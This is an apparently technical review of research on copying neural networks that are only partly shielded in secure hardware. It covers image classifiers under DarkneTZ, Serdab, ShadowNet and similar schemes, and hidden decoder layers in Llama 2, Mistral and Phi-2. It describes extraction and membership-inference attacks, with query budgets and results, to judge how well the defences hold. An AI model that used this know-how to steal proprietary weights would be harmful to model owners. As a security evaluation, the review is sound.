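| SOTER | A random 20% of the layers | The other layers, with their weights multiplied by a hidden number |
| ShadowNet | The ReLU steps | The convolution layers, disguised with noise and shuffling |

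Unlike the others, Serdab was designed to stop an untrusted cloud server from seeing users' pictures. The output of the first few layers no longer looks much like the original picture. A poor result against copying therefore doesn't mean that Serdab failed at its intended purpose.

ShadowNet exposes disguised weights, so the copier first has to remove the disguise. A convolution layer consists of filters, small grids of weights that slide across the image. ShadowNet adds a random mask to each filter, but a layer with 100 filters has only 20 masks to share. The GPU also receives the masks, shuffled in among the filters. The copier subtracts every item from every other. Subtracting a filter's own mask leaves the original filter, which the copier can recognise because its values vary far less than the random values in the masks. To undo the shuffling, the copier matches each filter to the most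 similar one in a public model. Zhang's team returned more than 95% of the filters to their correct positions this way.

### What the copier has

Most image classifiers begin as a public model, trained on a large photo collection, which the owner then trains further on private data. The copier can download the same public model. The attack has three steps:

1. The copier takes a public model with the victim's architecture or an equivalent one.
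2. They overwrite its weights with all the weights they can read on the device.
3. They send the victim real images and train the assembled copy on the labels that come back.

In the black-box baseline, the copier skips the second step but still has the public model and the same number of labels. The difference between the two results therefore measures how much the exposed layers help the copier.

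The public model contributes little against DarkneTZ. The exposed layers replace all of it except the head, which rarely has the victim's classes, so the copier probably has to learn that layer almost from scratch. The public model matters much more against Serdab, because its first four layers take the place of the hidden ones.

The study limits queries to 1% of the training set's size, which allows fewer than 500 labels for CIFAR-100, or under five per class. UTKFace, a set of face photographs that the study sorts into four racial groups, has 19,800 training images, so its limit is 198 queries.

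The victim returns only labels in every test. Zhang and colleagues support this assumption with a survey of the three most downloaded Android apps for each of eight tasks, including reading text, recognising speech and identifying faces. They searched Google Play and two Chinese app stores. All 24 entries, which cover 20 different apps because some face apps appear under more than one task, returned only the predicted label. The survey is good evidence that popular apps can do without showing confidence scores, but not that they hide the scores from the phone's owner, who could look for them in ordinary memory unless an enclave also chose the label.

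The label-only assumption most favors the schemes that leave the final layer outside the enclave. It is also incomplete for Serdab, since the owner can see the activations that leave the first four layers. Li and colleagues point out that a copier can train a replacement for a shielded segment on its visible inputs and outputs. If the segment is a single convolution layer, solving linear equations is enough. Those activations are hundreds or thousands of exact numbers per image, so they reveal far more than a label does. The benchmark attack uses only the final labels, so its figures may understate how easily someone could copy Serdab's hidden layers. DarkneTZ avoids this weakness because only a label leaves its enclave.

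### ResNet18 on CIFAR-100

Zhang and colleagues report seven measures for this victim under each kind of shielding. The first three concern copying and the last four concern membership.

| Measure | Nothing shielded | Last layer shielded | Everything shielded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy's task accuracy | 81.63% | 70.11% | 15.41% |
| Fidelity | 95.40% | 75.72% | 15.49% |
| Altered images that fool the victim | 100% | 99.68% | 25.98% |
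| Membership guesses from confidence | 82.75% | 81.10% | 50% |
| Membership guesses from gradients | 89.07% | 72.78% | 50% |
| Accuracy gap, training minus test images | 38.87 points | 41.29 points | 0 |
| Confidence gap, training minus test images | 44.68 points | 49.33 points | 0 |

Hiding the last layer reduced the copy's accuracy by 11.5 points, and hiding the other layers as well reduced it by another 54.7. At this budget, most of the protection from full shielding therefore comes from hiding the layers that DarkneTZ exposes.

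The reported fidelity for an unshielded victim is 95.40%, but it should be 100%, because a copier who can read every weight already has the victim. The copy's accuracy should also equal the victim's, which the study lists separately as 79.94%. The reason for these mismatches is unclear, so differences of a few points between columns are weak evidence, but the differences that matter here are much larger.

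Moving the last layer into the enclave lowered fidelity by about 20 points, more than it lowered accuracy. Combining the two figures as before, with a victim accuracy of 79.94%, shows that the copy agreed with the victim on 79 to 88% of the images the victim classified correctly and repeated 28 to 64% of its errors. The copy therefore keeps most of the victim's accuracy but doesn't reliably predict its mistakes.

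The third row is much worse for the defender. The attacker alters images by changing the input values by up to 0.03 in seven small steps, each chosen to push the copy towards a wrong answer. The score is the share of these images that also fool the victim. Across all 20 combinations, it averaged 99.7% with the last layer shielded, compared with 15.4% with everything shielded. Images altered using an AlexNet copy fooled its CIFAR-100 victim 95.15% of the time, even though the copy agreed with the victim on only 52.47% of ordinary test images.

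In this attack, the exposed layers let the attacker calculate exactly how each pixel affects the 512 features. A rough copy of the hidden layer is enough to show which way to push those features, and a large enough push moves the image across the victim's decision boundary as well as the copy's. Jagielski and colleagues had named the search for such images as a reason to want high fidelity, but moderate fidelity is enough when the attacker already has the exposed layers.

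### Other datasets and schemes

CIFAR-100 was the hardest of the four datasets for the copier. The table averages the results for five networks (AlexNet, two ResNets and two VGGs) on each dataset. STL10 is another set of photographs in ten classes.

| Dataset | Classes | Victim's accuracy | Copy's accuracy, last layer shielded | Fidelity, last layer shielded | Fidelity, everything shielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
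| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 90.9% | 85.8% | 89.5% | 16.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 72.4% | 62.7% | 71.8% | 13.4% |
| STL10 | 10 | 86.3% | 85.3% | 94.1% | 19.5% |
| UTKFace | 4 | 88.6% | 88.1% | 94.9% | 46.3% |

A copy of the UTKFace classifier trained on fewer than 200 labels agreed with the victim on about 95% of faces. The CIFAR-100 copier had more labels but had to spread them over 100 classes, and a head with 100 classes has 25 times as many weights as a head with four. These results fit the earlier account of a linear head, in which a copier can place the borders roughly with few labels if the features are well separated and every class gets some labels.

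The five schemes gave similar protection on average over the 12 main combinations.

| Scheme | Copy's average accuracy | Average multiple of the black-box baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing shielded | 84.2% | 4.28 |
| DarkneTZ | 78.3% | 3.92 |
| Serdab | 78.8% | 4.03 |
| Magnitude | 76.0% | 3.91 |
| SOTER | 73.1% | 3.76 |
| ShadowNet | 78.2% | 3.98 |
| Everything shielded | 24.3% | 1.00 |

The study gives 4.28 for ShadowNet, the same as for an unshielded victim, but its 12 accuracy figures work out to 3.98. Either way, ShadowNet offers little protection. SOTER held copies to the lowest average accuracy, but it put a fifth of the layers in the enclave, so its protection takes much more time than DarkneTZ's.

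With the two deeper networks included, DarkneTZ's multiple rises to 4.27. Li and colleagues conclude that no existing scheme protects as well as fully shielding the victim, and they describe this result as consistent across networks. Two of their 20 results for Magnitude are exceptions. Under Magnitude, the copy of a ResNet34 trained on CIFAR-10 was 14.31% accurate, close to the baseline of 12.07%, and the copy of the ResNet34 trained on UTKFace scored slightly below the baseline. But the copy of the smaller ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 reached 89.92%. Such a large gap between two similar networks looks more like a failed training run than reliable protection, though repeated runs would be needed to tell.

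DarkneTZ has no such exception. Its least accurate copy, of AlexNet on CIFAR-100, scored 41.57% against a baseline of 10.68%, and the victim itself was only 56.46% accurate.

### Why the baseline is so low

The multiple of 3.92 is large partly because the copies of fully shielded victims are so inaccurate. It would fall if those copies improved, even if the copies of DarkneTZ victims stayed the same. On CIFAR-10, the copies of fully shielded victims averaged 16.4% accuracy, where guessing would give 10%. The UTKFace baseline of about 46% may be little better than always naming the largest group.

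The tiny budget is the obvious cause, but the training settings may also have contributed. In a small test on language tasks, Zhang and colleagues copied a fully shielded BART, a pretrained language model, that judged whether film reviews were positive. The copy scored 50.92%, no better than guessing. The training set for this task has about 67,000 sentences, so the budget would have allowed several hundred labels. A pretrained model would normally learn something from that many, so its failure suggests that the training settings suited the baseline badly. A stronger attack on fully shielded victims would not change the quality of the copies of split victims, but the exposed layers would explain a smaller share of that quality.

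Zhang's team also tested 12 query budgets from 50 to 30,000, the largest equal to 60% of the CIFAR-100 training set. They compared fully shielded victims with victims protected by their own design, which keeps private training out of the exposed layers, and found no significant difference in the accuracy of the copies (p = 0.81). For both kinds of victim, larger copy networks tended to have higher fidelity. Altered images transferred best from copies with the victim's architecture.

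The sweep left out DarkneTZ and the other four schemes, so it can't show how quickly the advantage of having the exposed layers fades as labels accumulate. Earlier results from Shafran and colleagues, who attacked a fully hidden ResNet-34, give a rough idea. That model was 95.54% accurate on CIFAR-10, close to the 95.47% of Zhang's ResNet18. Copying from labels worked about as well as copying from probabilities in their test.

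| Victim on CIFAR-10 | Queries | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, everything shielded | Under 500 | 19.88% |
| ResNet18, last layer shielded | Under 500 | 87.55% |
| ResNet-34, fully hidden | 5,000 | about 79% |
| ResNet-34, fully hidden | 25,000 | about 92% |

The two studies differ in architecture and training, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the baseline copy's accuracy rises steeply with more queries. With under 500 queries, the copy of the split ResNet18 was 4.4 times as accurate as the baseline copy. With 5,000, even a perfect copy would be about 1.2 times as accurate as a copy of a fully hidden victim.

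The advantage of the exposed layers is therefore better measured in queries saved. With them, a copier needed fewer than 500 labels for a result that otherwise took somewhere between 5,000 and 25,000, a saving of at least 90%. This matters much more to a copier with few suitable images than to one with thousands.

### How much of the network must go inside

A designer can shield more layers if one is not enough. Zhang and colleagues extended the shielded part backwards from the output, one block at a time, and repeated the attack at each step. They looked for the smallest shielded part that brought the attack's results within a set tolerance of the black-box baseline, and measured its size as a share of the network's arithmetic operations.

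To protect against copying, the enclave had to do 82.13% of the computation on average. In eight of the 12 combinations, it had to run the whole network. In the other four, its share ranged from 37.46% to 69.23%. Three of those four were UTKFace classifiers, for which the baseline copies were already about 46% accurate, so the attack's accuracy had a smaller drop to reach the baseline.

The study estimates that an enclave computes about 30 times slower than a GPU. Excluding data transfer time, a network with 82.13% of its work in the enclave would take about 25 times as long as one run wholly on the GPU, compared with 30 times for a fully shielded network. Splitting the network would therefore cut running time by only about 17% compared with full shielding, while making the design more complex.

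No simple rule predicts how many layers of a new model need shielding. AlexNet required full shielding on CIFAR-10 but only 39.44% on STL10, although both datasets have ten classes. A vendor would have to run the attacks on each model at each possible split, and a stronger attack published later could change the result.

Membership inference required much less shielding than copying. On average, shielding 16.51% of the computation, starting from the output end, reduced the attack to chance. For ResNet18 the share was 23.97% on all four datasets. Across 20 combinations, Li and colleagues report averages of 82.73% for copying and 20.97% for membership inference.

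### Why membership inference seems to need less

The two attacks use different information in the exposed layers. Copying depends on features that separate the classes, and training on private data improves those features throughout the network. As long as some of the improved layers are exposed, the attacker has a better starting point for copying than someone with only the public model. Zhang and colleagues regard this as the basic weakness of any scheme that trains the network first and then splits it.

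Membership inference relies on signs that the network has memorised particular images, such as unusually high confidence on images from the training set. The final layers turn features into confidence, so replacing them removes much of this evidence. The copier builds the new layers from a public model and a few hundred labels, without training them on most of the private images. The exposed early layers may still hold traces of those images, but an attack that uses only the copy's confidence can miss those traces.

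The 16.51% figure also depends heavily on how one measures membership leakage. The table gives the share of computation that had to run inside the secure hardware to reach the baseline on each of the study's seven measures. The shares for fidelity, altered images, gradients and the two gaps are averages of the published results for the same 12 combinations.

| Measure | Share of computation shielded from the output end |
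|---|---|
| Copy's task accuracy | 82.1% |
| Fidelity | 82.1% |
| Altered images that fool the victim | 94.8% |
| Membership guesses from confidence | 16.5% |
| Membership guesses from gradients | 15.0% |
| Accuracy gap between training and test images | 75.7% |
| Confidence gap between training and test images | 91.8% |

The two membership attacks stopped working early, but long after that the copies still behaved differently on the victim's training images than on new ones, which an attacker could exploit. For example, if a copy is 10 points more accurate on training images, an attacker who knows the true labels could guess "training image" whenever the copy is right and succeed 55% of the time on an even mix of training and new images. One particular attack fails at 16.51%, but membership leakage may continue past that point because of the remaining gaps, even if they were small.

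The 50% baseline for membership inference is questionable too. The study uses it on the grounds that the copy of a fully shielded victim contains nothing about the private images. But the labels the victim returns can leak membership. The ResNet18 used in the membership tests on CIFAR-100 was 99.99% accurate on its training images and 61.69% accurate on new ones. An attacker who knows the true labels could guess "training image" whenever the victim answers correctly. They would be right about nearly all the training images and 38.31% of the new ones, or 69% overall.

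The same calculation for all 12 victims gives an average of 61%. The attack averaged 64% on DarkneTZ and 70% on unshielded victims. If the baseline is 61% instead of 50%, shielding the last layer removes most of the extra membership leakage. DarkneTZ therefore looks better at its original purpose than it does in the benchmark, although some leakage remains even when the whole network is in the enclave and outputs only labels.

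### What the benchmark leaves out about labels

All the copiers in these tests received only labels, so the results don't show how much probabilities would have helped. With the last layer shielded, the copy of ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 fell 24 points short of perfect fidelity. The small number of queries and the lack of probabilities both contributed to that shortfall, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

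The algebra of a linear head suggests that having only labels accounts for most of the shortfall in fidelity. With exact probabilities, 513 varied answers would be enough to recover every score difference in the head. The copied head would then give the same labels as the victim's on every input, apart from rounding. The study's limit of fewer than 500 queries is just below that number. With labels alone, a similar number of queries gave 75.72% fidelity.

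For UTKFace, withholding probabilities must reduce fidelity much less, because fidelity with labels was already about 95%. Withholding them thus appears to protect a shielded head far better when it has many classes. The researchers could easily test this directly by giving the same copier the victim's probabilities for the same images and training a second copy from the same starting weights.

The training method may also explain some of the shortfall. Training the whole assembled copy on a few hundred labels can move the exposed layers away from the victim's exact weights. A copier who froze those layers and trained only the head would avoid this and might do better than the benchmark attack.

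### Does returning only labels make a shielded last layer safe?

A defender could argue that the exposed layers are useless without the head, the one layer that turns features into answers. The head of this ResNet18 holds 51,300 numbers, and fewer than 500 labels carry at most about 3,300 bits of information. By the earlier worst-case estimate, a copier would need around a million labels to match 95% of the victim's decisions.

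A useful copy doesn't need the 51,300 numbers, so the arithmetic, though correct, doesn't show how hard it is to build one. The owner has already trained the exposed layers to separate the classes, and the copier only has to find out which region belongs to which class. In the benchmark, a few hundred labels were enough to make copies that kept 94 to 99% of the victim's average accuracy on the three datasets with four or ten classes. On CIFAR-100, the best case for the defender, the copies still kept 87%.

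The strength of the defence also depends on the query limit, which is assumed rather than enforced by the hardware. Zhang and colleagues take 30 images a second as the minimum speed for a real-time service on a device. At that speed, an attacker who owns the device could collect 500 labels in 17 seconds and 30,000 in 17 minutes. Even a ResNet18 running entirely inside an enclave on their test computer handled 7.67 images a second, enough for 30,000 labels in just over an hour. The attacker would probably spend longer finding suitable images than sending them.

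A limit on how many queries the enclave answers would make many products unusable if it were low enough to protect the head. A camera app that classifies every frame would reach 500 queries during ordinary use, and the enclave can't easily distinguish a customer's photographs from an attacker's.

Hiding the last layer stops the owner from simply taking a finished classifier off the device, makes the copy less faithful when there are many classes, and seems to remove much of the extra membership leakage. It provides almost no protection against altered images, because the attacker can build them from the layers that DarkneTZ leaves unshielded.

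## Replacing the last decoder layer of Llama 2 and other language models

A language model such as Llama 2 turns each token into a list of numbers, or vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of decoder layers. Each layer mixes information between tokens through attention, then processes each token separately in a small network called an MLP. It adds the results to the vectors it received, and the last layer passes its output to the head. In *Position*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested how well a customer could rebuild one or two hidden decoder layers when the vendor provides all the others. The work appeared at the 2025 EMNLP conference as *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment*.

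The vendor exposes layers here mainly so that customers can adapt the model, rather than for speed. A bank or hospital can train the exposed layers of a commercial model on its own servers, without sending its private records to the vendor. The choice of which layers to hide hardly affects how well this training works. After further training on mathematics, Llama2-70B solved 62.4% of the school problems in the GSM8K test with its first two layers hidden and 62.5% with its last two hidden.

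### How the attack works

The copier knows the shape of the hidden layer but not its weights, so they replace it with a layer of the same shape and random weights. They then send prompts to the victim model and train the assembled copy on the responses. Huang and colleagues tried three variants.

| Variant | What the copier trains | What the copy learns to match |
|---|---|---|
| FT-all | The replacement layer and all exposed layers | The victim's final output |
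| FT-closed | The replacement layer only | The victim's final output |
| SEM | The replacement layer only | The vectors that leave the hidden layer |

The standard attack used 51,000 prompts. Half came from Alpaca, a collection of instructions, and half from training questions for MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. In the first two variants, most copies were trained on the full set of prompts five times in batches of 128, or about 2,000 updates. The 70-billion-weight copy was trained on it three times, or about 1,200 updates.

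Huang and colleagues then gave the copy and the victim the same 16 benchmarks and divided one score by the other. For a hidden set of layers $I$, the distillation ratio is

$$R(I) = \frac{\text{expected benchmark score of the copy}}{\text{expected benchmark score of the victim}}.$$

A ratio of 100% means that the copy scores as well as the victim.

### Tokens, probabilities or hidden vectors

SEM's targets are the hidden layer's exact output vectors, so it is not a label-only attack. It is unclear whether the other two variants are, because the paper calls their targets the model's "semantic output" and never specifies whether that means text or probabilities.

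FT-all and FT-closed are probably label-only attacks that train on the victim's text, with each token of its answer serving as one label. The paper describes the outputs as "training labels", and the code builds on llama-recipes, Meta's scripts for ordinary fine-tuning, which trains a model on text. The appendix mentions raw scores as targets only for one other design under SEM.

The head, however, was almost certainly exposed. According to the appendix, the last-layer design, which the paper names after DarkneTZ, leaves everything open except the final decoder layer. The reported share of hidden weights, 3.16%, is consistent with this. In Llama2-7B, a decoder layer has about 202 million weights, or 3.0% of the model. Including the head's 131 million would raise the share to 4.9%.

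The copier could therefore have read every token's score, so the hardware would not force the copier to learn from tokens alone. The copier would also not need to recover the head from scores, as the attacks on commercial models did. To release only tokens, a design would have to shield the head and the step that chooses each token as well. The copier would then have more weights to learn and no output vectors to learn them from, so these experiments probably overstate how easy that design is to copy.

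With the last layer of Llama2-70B hidden, the three variants scored almost the same, at 77.9% for FT-all, 78.1% for FT-closed and 77.4% for SEM. A vector in this model contains 8,192 numbers, far more information than a token. If such rich targets did not improve the copies, something other than missing information probably limited them, such as the amount of training or the choice of prompts. However, SEM also used a different loss, learning rate and number of passes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of replacing labels with richer outputs.

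### Last layer against first layers

The position of the hidden layer made a very large difference. SOLID, the design Huang and colleagues propose, hides one or two layers at the start of the stack. The table gives the average distillation ratios under FT-all.

| Victim | Last layer hidden | First layers hidden (SOLID) | Everything hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B (80 layers) | 77.9% | 21.9%, two layers | 22.8% |
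| Llama2-7B (32 layers) | 86.5% | 25.3%, one layer | 25.9% |
| Mistral-7B (32 layers) | 73.7% | 22.5%, one layer | 22.8% |
| Phi-2 (32 layers) | 88.9% | 23.9%, two layers | 22.4% |

The number of hidden layers does not explain the gap, although SOLID hid more layers than the last-layer design in two of the four models. When the researchers hid two layers of Llama2-70B, the ratio was 74.9% for the last two and 21.7% for the first two.

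More data widened the gap. The researchers repeated the attack on Llama2-7B with up to ten times as many examples.

| Examples | Last layer hidden | First layer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 51,000 | 86.5% | 25.3% |
| 100,000 | 89.1% | 25.3% |
| 200,000 | 91.3% | 25.2% |
| 300,000 | 94.5% | 25.5% |
| 500,000 | 96.9% | 25.8% |

For the last layer, the shortfall shrank from 13.5 points to 3.1. Some of that improvement may come from more varied data rather than more data, since the larger sets included medical questions, programming discussions, mathematics and other material that the smallest set lacked.

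If the targets were tokens, the 51,000 answers held too little information for the copy to recover the last layer's exact weights. At 512 tokens per example, the set contains at most 26 million tokens. Each token is one of 32,000 possibilities, so it carries at most 15 bits. The total is about 390 million bits, or fewer than two for each of the 202 million hidden weights, whereas the researchers stored each weight in 16 bits. As with the image classifiers, a copy can match most of the victim's performance without being the same network.

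### Why the floor is about 22%

The copy kept almost none of the victim's ability. The ratio of 22% overstates how much it kept because eight of the benchmarks are multiple choice, and a model that guesses gets a quarter or a half of the questions right.

On MMLU, which has four choices per question, Llama2-70B scored 63.1%. The copy made with everything hidden scored 23.0%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, but its distillation ratio was still 36.5%. On PIQA, a two-choice test of everyday physics, Llama2-70B scored 80.7%, so guessing, which gets 50%, would give a ratio of 62%.

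The average ratio is the mean over 17 scores, with one benchmark counted twice under different scoring rules. A copy that guessed on the eight multiple-choice tests and got zero on the other nine scores would have an average ratio of 23.0% against Llama2-70B. The actual copies reached 21.9% with the first two layers hidden and 22.8% with everything hidden, so both were at the level of guessing.

Subtracting the floor also lowers the figures for the last layer. For Llama2-70B, the copy covered 55.1 of the 77.2 points between the fully hidden result and a perfect score, or 71%. The same calculation gives 82% for Llama2-7B, 66% for Mistral-7B and 86% for Phi-2. These copies are still useful, but those of Llama2-70B and Mistral-7B lack roughly a third of the ability above guessing.

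### Choosing an answer and writing one

What is missing depends on the kind of task. The next table shows Llama2-70B with two layers hidden at either end.

| Benchmark | Answer format | Victim | Copy, last two hidden | Copy, first two hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA, everyday physics | 2 choices | 80.7% | 79.1% | 50.5% |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 4 choices | 63.1% | 63.6% | 23.2% |
| TriviaQA, trivia | Written | 73.5% | 52.7% | 0% |
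| GSM8K, school mathematics | Written | 53.2% | 27.8% | 0% |
| HumanEval, programming | Written | 25.0% | 13.4% | 0% |
| SQuAD, exact answer from a passage | Written | 51.2% | 1.5% | 0% |

With the last two layers hidden, the ratios average 97% on the eight multiple-choice tests and 56% on the nine other scores. A copier therefore gets nearly all of the original model's performance on multiple-choice questions, but about half of its performance on writing programs or solving problems.

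Written answers are harder for the copy partly because errors build up. If the copy picks the victim's token 99% of the time at each step, it reproduces a 100-token solution exactly with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. A different token doesn't always spoil the solution, but a wrong digit in the middle of a calculation usually does. Format may also explain some of the loss. On SQuAD, the share of exact answers fell drastically, but a score for overlapping words fell less, from 67.4 to 35.6, so the copy often had some of the right words.

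The number of hidden layers also affects how well the copy performs. The copy of Llama2-70B kept 79.6% of the victim's GSM8K score when only the last layer was hidden, but 52% when the last two were. The average ratio across all benchmarks fell by just 3 points, from 77.9% to 74.9%, so it reflects little of the GSM8K loss.

### A score ratio is not fidelity

Huang and colleagues name fidelity as one of the copier's goals but report only benchmark scores. On MMLU, the copy made with the last two layers hidden scored 63.6%, or 101% of the victim's 63.1%. With these scores, the two models could agree on anywhere from 26.7% to 99.5% of the questions, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. If their mistakes were independent and spread evenly over the three wrong choices, they would agree on about 45%.

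A copy that scores above 100% of its victim's accuracy must answer some questions differently. Llama2-7B scored 45.8% on MMLU, and the copy made with its last layer hidden reached 110% of that, or about 50%. The two must have differed on at least one question in 25. Half of the copy's training prompts were questions from MMLU's own training set, which may have raised its score.

*A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment* calls the result of the last-layer attack a functionally equivalent replica. Judging by the scores, the copy has similar ability to the original, which is a much weaker result than producing identical outputs on every input.

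The experiments also lack a control that would show how much the victim's answers contributed. Alpaca and MMLU include their own answers, so a copier could train the same assembled model on those without querying the victim. If that copy also reached 86.5% for Llama2-7B, the exposed layers and public data would account for the whole result, and withholding the victim's probabilities could not have made any difference.

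### Where the change happens

Hiding one layer at a time shows how protection decreases along the stack, whose layers are numbered from 0 to 31. Each ratio below is the copy's average score divided by the victim's. This raises the floor, and the bottom row gives the new floor for each model.

| Hidden layer | Llama2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.8% | 26.4% |
| 14 | 31.9% | 28.2% |
| 16 | 36.9% | 28.8% |
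| 20 | 51.0% | 29.8% |
| 24 | 68.9% | 42.1% |
| 28 | 80.3% | 48.6% |
| 30 | 86.2% | 64.1% |
| All 32 | 31.4% | 26.1% |

In Llama2-7B, when the researchers hid any single layer they tested in the first half, the copy did no better than guessing. The copies improved steadily when the hidden layer came after layer 14. In Mistral-7B, this protection lasted until the hidden layer was in the early twenties. In Phi-2, only hiding the first two layers protected the model this well. Hiding the next two let the copy reach 55.9%, against a floor of 25.6%.

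SOLID therefore has to find the right layers for each model, using a score called distillation difficulty. Computing this score takes much less work than attacking every possible choice of layers. Across the four larger models in that comparison, the score's correlation with the average ratio ranged from −0.92 to −0.98, so it predicts well which layers are hard to replace.

### The transition-layer theorem

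Huang and colleagues offer a theorem about transformers, the type of network all these language models use, to explain the change. *Enhancing the Resilience of LLMs Against Grey-Box Extractions* (Huang et al., 2024), an earlier workshop paper, states the result for an infinitely deep transformer. Such a network has a transition layer, and replacing a layer before it ruins the output.

The proof uses a simplified layer. Let $X$ be a table with one row of features per token. The layer computes

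$$\varphi(X) = X + AX,$$

where $A$ contains the attention weights. Every row of $A$ is positive and sums to one, so the layer adds to each token a weighted average of all the tokens.

$X$ is the sum of a common part, which is the same for every token, and the differences between tokens. Averaging identical rows returns the same row, so the common part doubles at each layer. The differences grow more slowly, by a factor of at most $1+\beta$ per layer, because averaging shrinks them. Here $\beta$ is below 1 and depends on how large the attention weights can be.

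Suppose the copier replaces a layer at a fraction $\alpha$ of the depth of a network with $L$ layers. The wrong weights disturb the common part, and the remaining $(1-\alpha)L$ layers double that disturbance each time. By the end, the size of the differences relative to the common part is at most proportional to

$$\left(\frac{1+\beta}{2^{\,1-\alpha}}\right)^{L}.$$

This shrinks to zero as $L$ grows if

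$$\alpha < \alpha^* = \log_2\frac{2}{1+\beta}.$$

Every token then ends up with essentially the same vector, so the vectors no longer distinguish one position in the text from another. If $\alpha$ is above $\alpha^*$, some networks keep the differences between token vectors. With $\beta = 0.5$, the transition comes at 41.5% of the depth, or around layer 13 of 32, which is close to the result for Llama2-7B.

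That match is weak evidence, because the theorem does not give a value for $\beta$. As $\beta$ goes from 0 to 1, the transition moves from the end of the network to the beginning, so the formula can fit Llama, Mistral and Phi. The simplified layer also omits the MLP, which holds about two thirds of the weights in a Llama2-7B layer. The theorem assumes infinitely many layers, while real networks have a few dozen.

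The theorem also allows for exceptions, since it shows that replacement fails for all weights except a set so small that a random choice would never land in it. But a copier uses training to search for unusual weights that work, rather than choosing at random. Nearly all random weights are useless for the last layer too.

The published proof also relies on a false lemma, that a layer always exactly doubles the total of each feature over all tokens. For example, if two tokens have feature values 1 and −1, and both give 60% of their attention to the first token and 40% to the second, each gains 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The total rises from 0 to 0.4, but the lemma requires it to stay at 0. If the lemma were true, replacing a layer could not change the total either, so the argument would not depend on the layer's position. The theorem is best taken as the intuition that an early mistake passes through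 more layers that can amplify it than a late one does.

### Hard to copy or hard to train?

The experiments fit that intuition, but they don't rule out a better attack on early layers. As with Serdab, the device owner can read the exact vectors that enter and leave the hidden part. SEM used those vectors, yet its copy of Llama2-7B scored 25.0%, which is no better than guessing. Since the attack had this information, the problem seems to be in how the copy was trained.

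When the researchers hid about 160 million of the 202 million weights in the first layer of Llama2-7B, the copy reached 54.7%, well above the 31.4% floor. Hiding the other 42 million as well brought it down to 29.5%, slightly below the floor. Training may have had enough correct weights to start from only when those 42 million were left exposed.

In OPT-350M, an older model with 350 million weights, hiding the early layers gave no special protection. The copies reached 88.8% of the original's score with the first set of layers hidden, 85.4% with the last set hidden and 81.1% with the best choice, a set in the middle. These figures are high partly because the original is weak, averaging only 25.0% on the benchmarks. A copy made with everything hidden averages 15.3%, which puts the floor for guessing at 61% of the original's score. The copies kept 71%, 63% and 52% of the original's ability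 above that floor. Distillation difficulty was a poor predictor here too, with a correlation of only −0.33. Huang and colleagues list reduced effectiveness on small models as a limitation, which matters for phones and cameras because they are most likely to run small models.

### A failed copy trained on probabilities

A result in *Taylor Unswift* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict the last-layer attack. The copier learned from the victim's full output probabilities and still produced a useless model.

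The experiment tested TaylorMLP, a way to release a model without an enclave while withholding some of its weights. It replaces part of each MLP with the terms of a Taylor series, a sum of powers that approximates the original calculation. The model still gives nearly the same answers, but more slowly. In Llama-3-8B, this hid 1.31 billion weights across all 32 layers.

To play the copier, the researchers filled the hidden weights with random numbers, kept the trained values of the others, and trained the model to match the original's output distribution. They measured the result by perplexity on Wikipedia text. If a model gives the correct next token probability $p_t$ at position $t$ of a text with $N$ tokens, its perplexity is

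$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln p_t\right).$$

A perplexity of 100 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 100 tokens. The original had a perplexity of 12.72 and the copy 256.62, so the copy gave the correct token about a twentieth of the probability that the original did, on a geometric average. When asked to fill in missing words in a passage about a Chinese poet, the copy repeated one meaningless string.

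The two experiments differ in almost every respect that could matter.

| | Last layer hidden | TaylorMLP |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
| Hidden weights | 202 million | 1.31 billion |
| Location | All of the last decoder layer | Part of the MLP in every layer |
| Training targets | Final output, probably tokens | Probabilities |
| Training data | 51,000 examples, five passes | 35,600 texts, one pass |
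| Updates | About 2,000 | About 560 |
| Result | 86.5% of benchmark scores | Perplexity of 256.62 against 12.72 |

The TaylorMLP copier had 6.5 times as many weights to learn and trained on a seventh as many examples, counting repeats, so it got about 46 times less training per hidden weight. The hidden weights also included parts of the earliest layers, where the attacks on Llama 2 failed too. Soft outputs did not make up for these disadvantages.

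Wang and colleagues report one copy after one short run, with no curve showing whether perplexity was still falling. This is not enough evidence to conclude that distillation cannot rebuild hidden MLP weights. Continuing that run, or hiding the same share of the MLP in the last layer only, would help separate the effect of training from that of location.

Nor does the failed copy show that TaylorMLP keeps its weights secret. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (2025) presents an attack that extracts the hidden parameters and concludes that the scheme misses its security goals. The algebra makes this unsurprising. For a hidden weight $W$ and bias $b$, the released numbers beyond the first have the form

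$$\Theta_n = \frac{W\,g^{(n)}(z_0+b)}{n!},$$

where $g^{(n)}$ is the $n$th derivative of a publicly known function and the user also receives $z_0$. Dividing $\Theta_1$ by $\Theta_2$ cancels $W$ and leaves an equation with $b$ as its only unknown. Once the copier has $b$, either number gives $W$. An enclave releases no such numbers, so this attack doesn't carry over to shielded layers.

### Attacks on newer models

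Llama 2, Mistral-7B and Phi-2 all date from 2023. Work from 2026 covers newer models and stronger attacks, but those attacks use more information than labels. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) presents Collapse, an attack on designs that disguise the weights kept outside the enclave, as ShadowNet does for image classifiers. Collapse recovers parameters from the disguised weights, so its success would reveal little about a layer that never leaves the enclave.

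*Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) is closer to the attacks on hidden layers. A defender converts the parts of a model into a locked form, and an attacker trains replacements for them. In the test, on Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from 2025, the attacker first fitted each replacement to the behaviour of the locked part it replaced, then trained the whole copy on the highest scores in the locked model's output. Those scores are soft outputs, so this experiment doesn't test copying from labels alone either.

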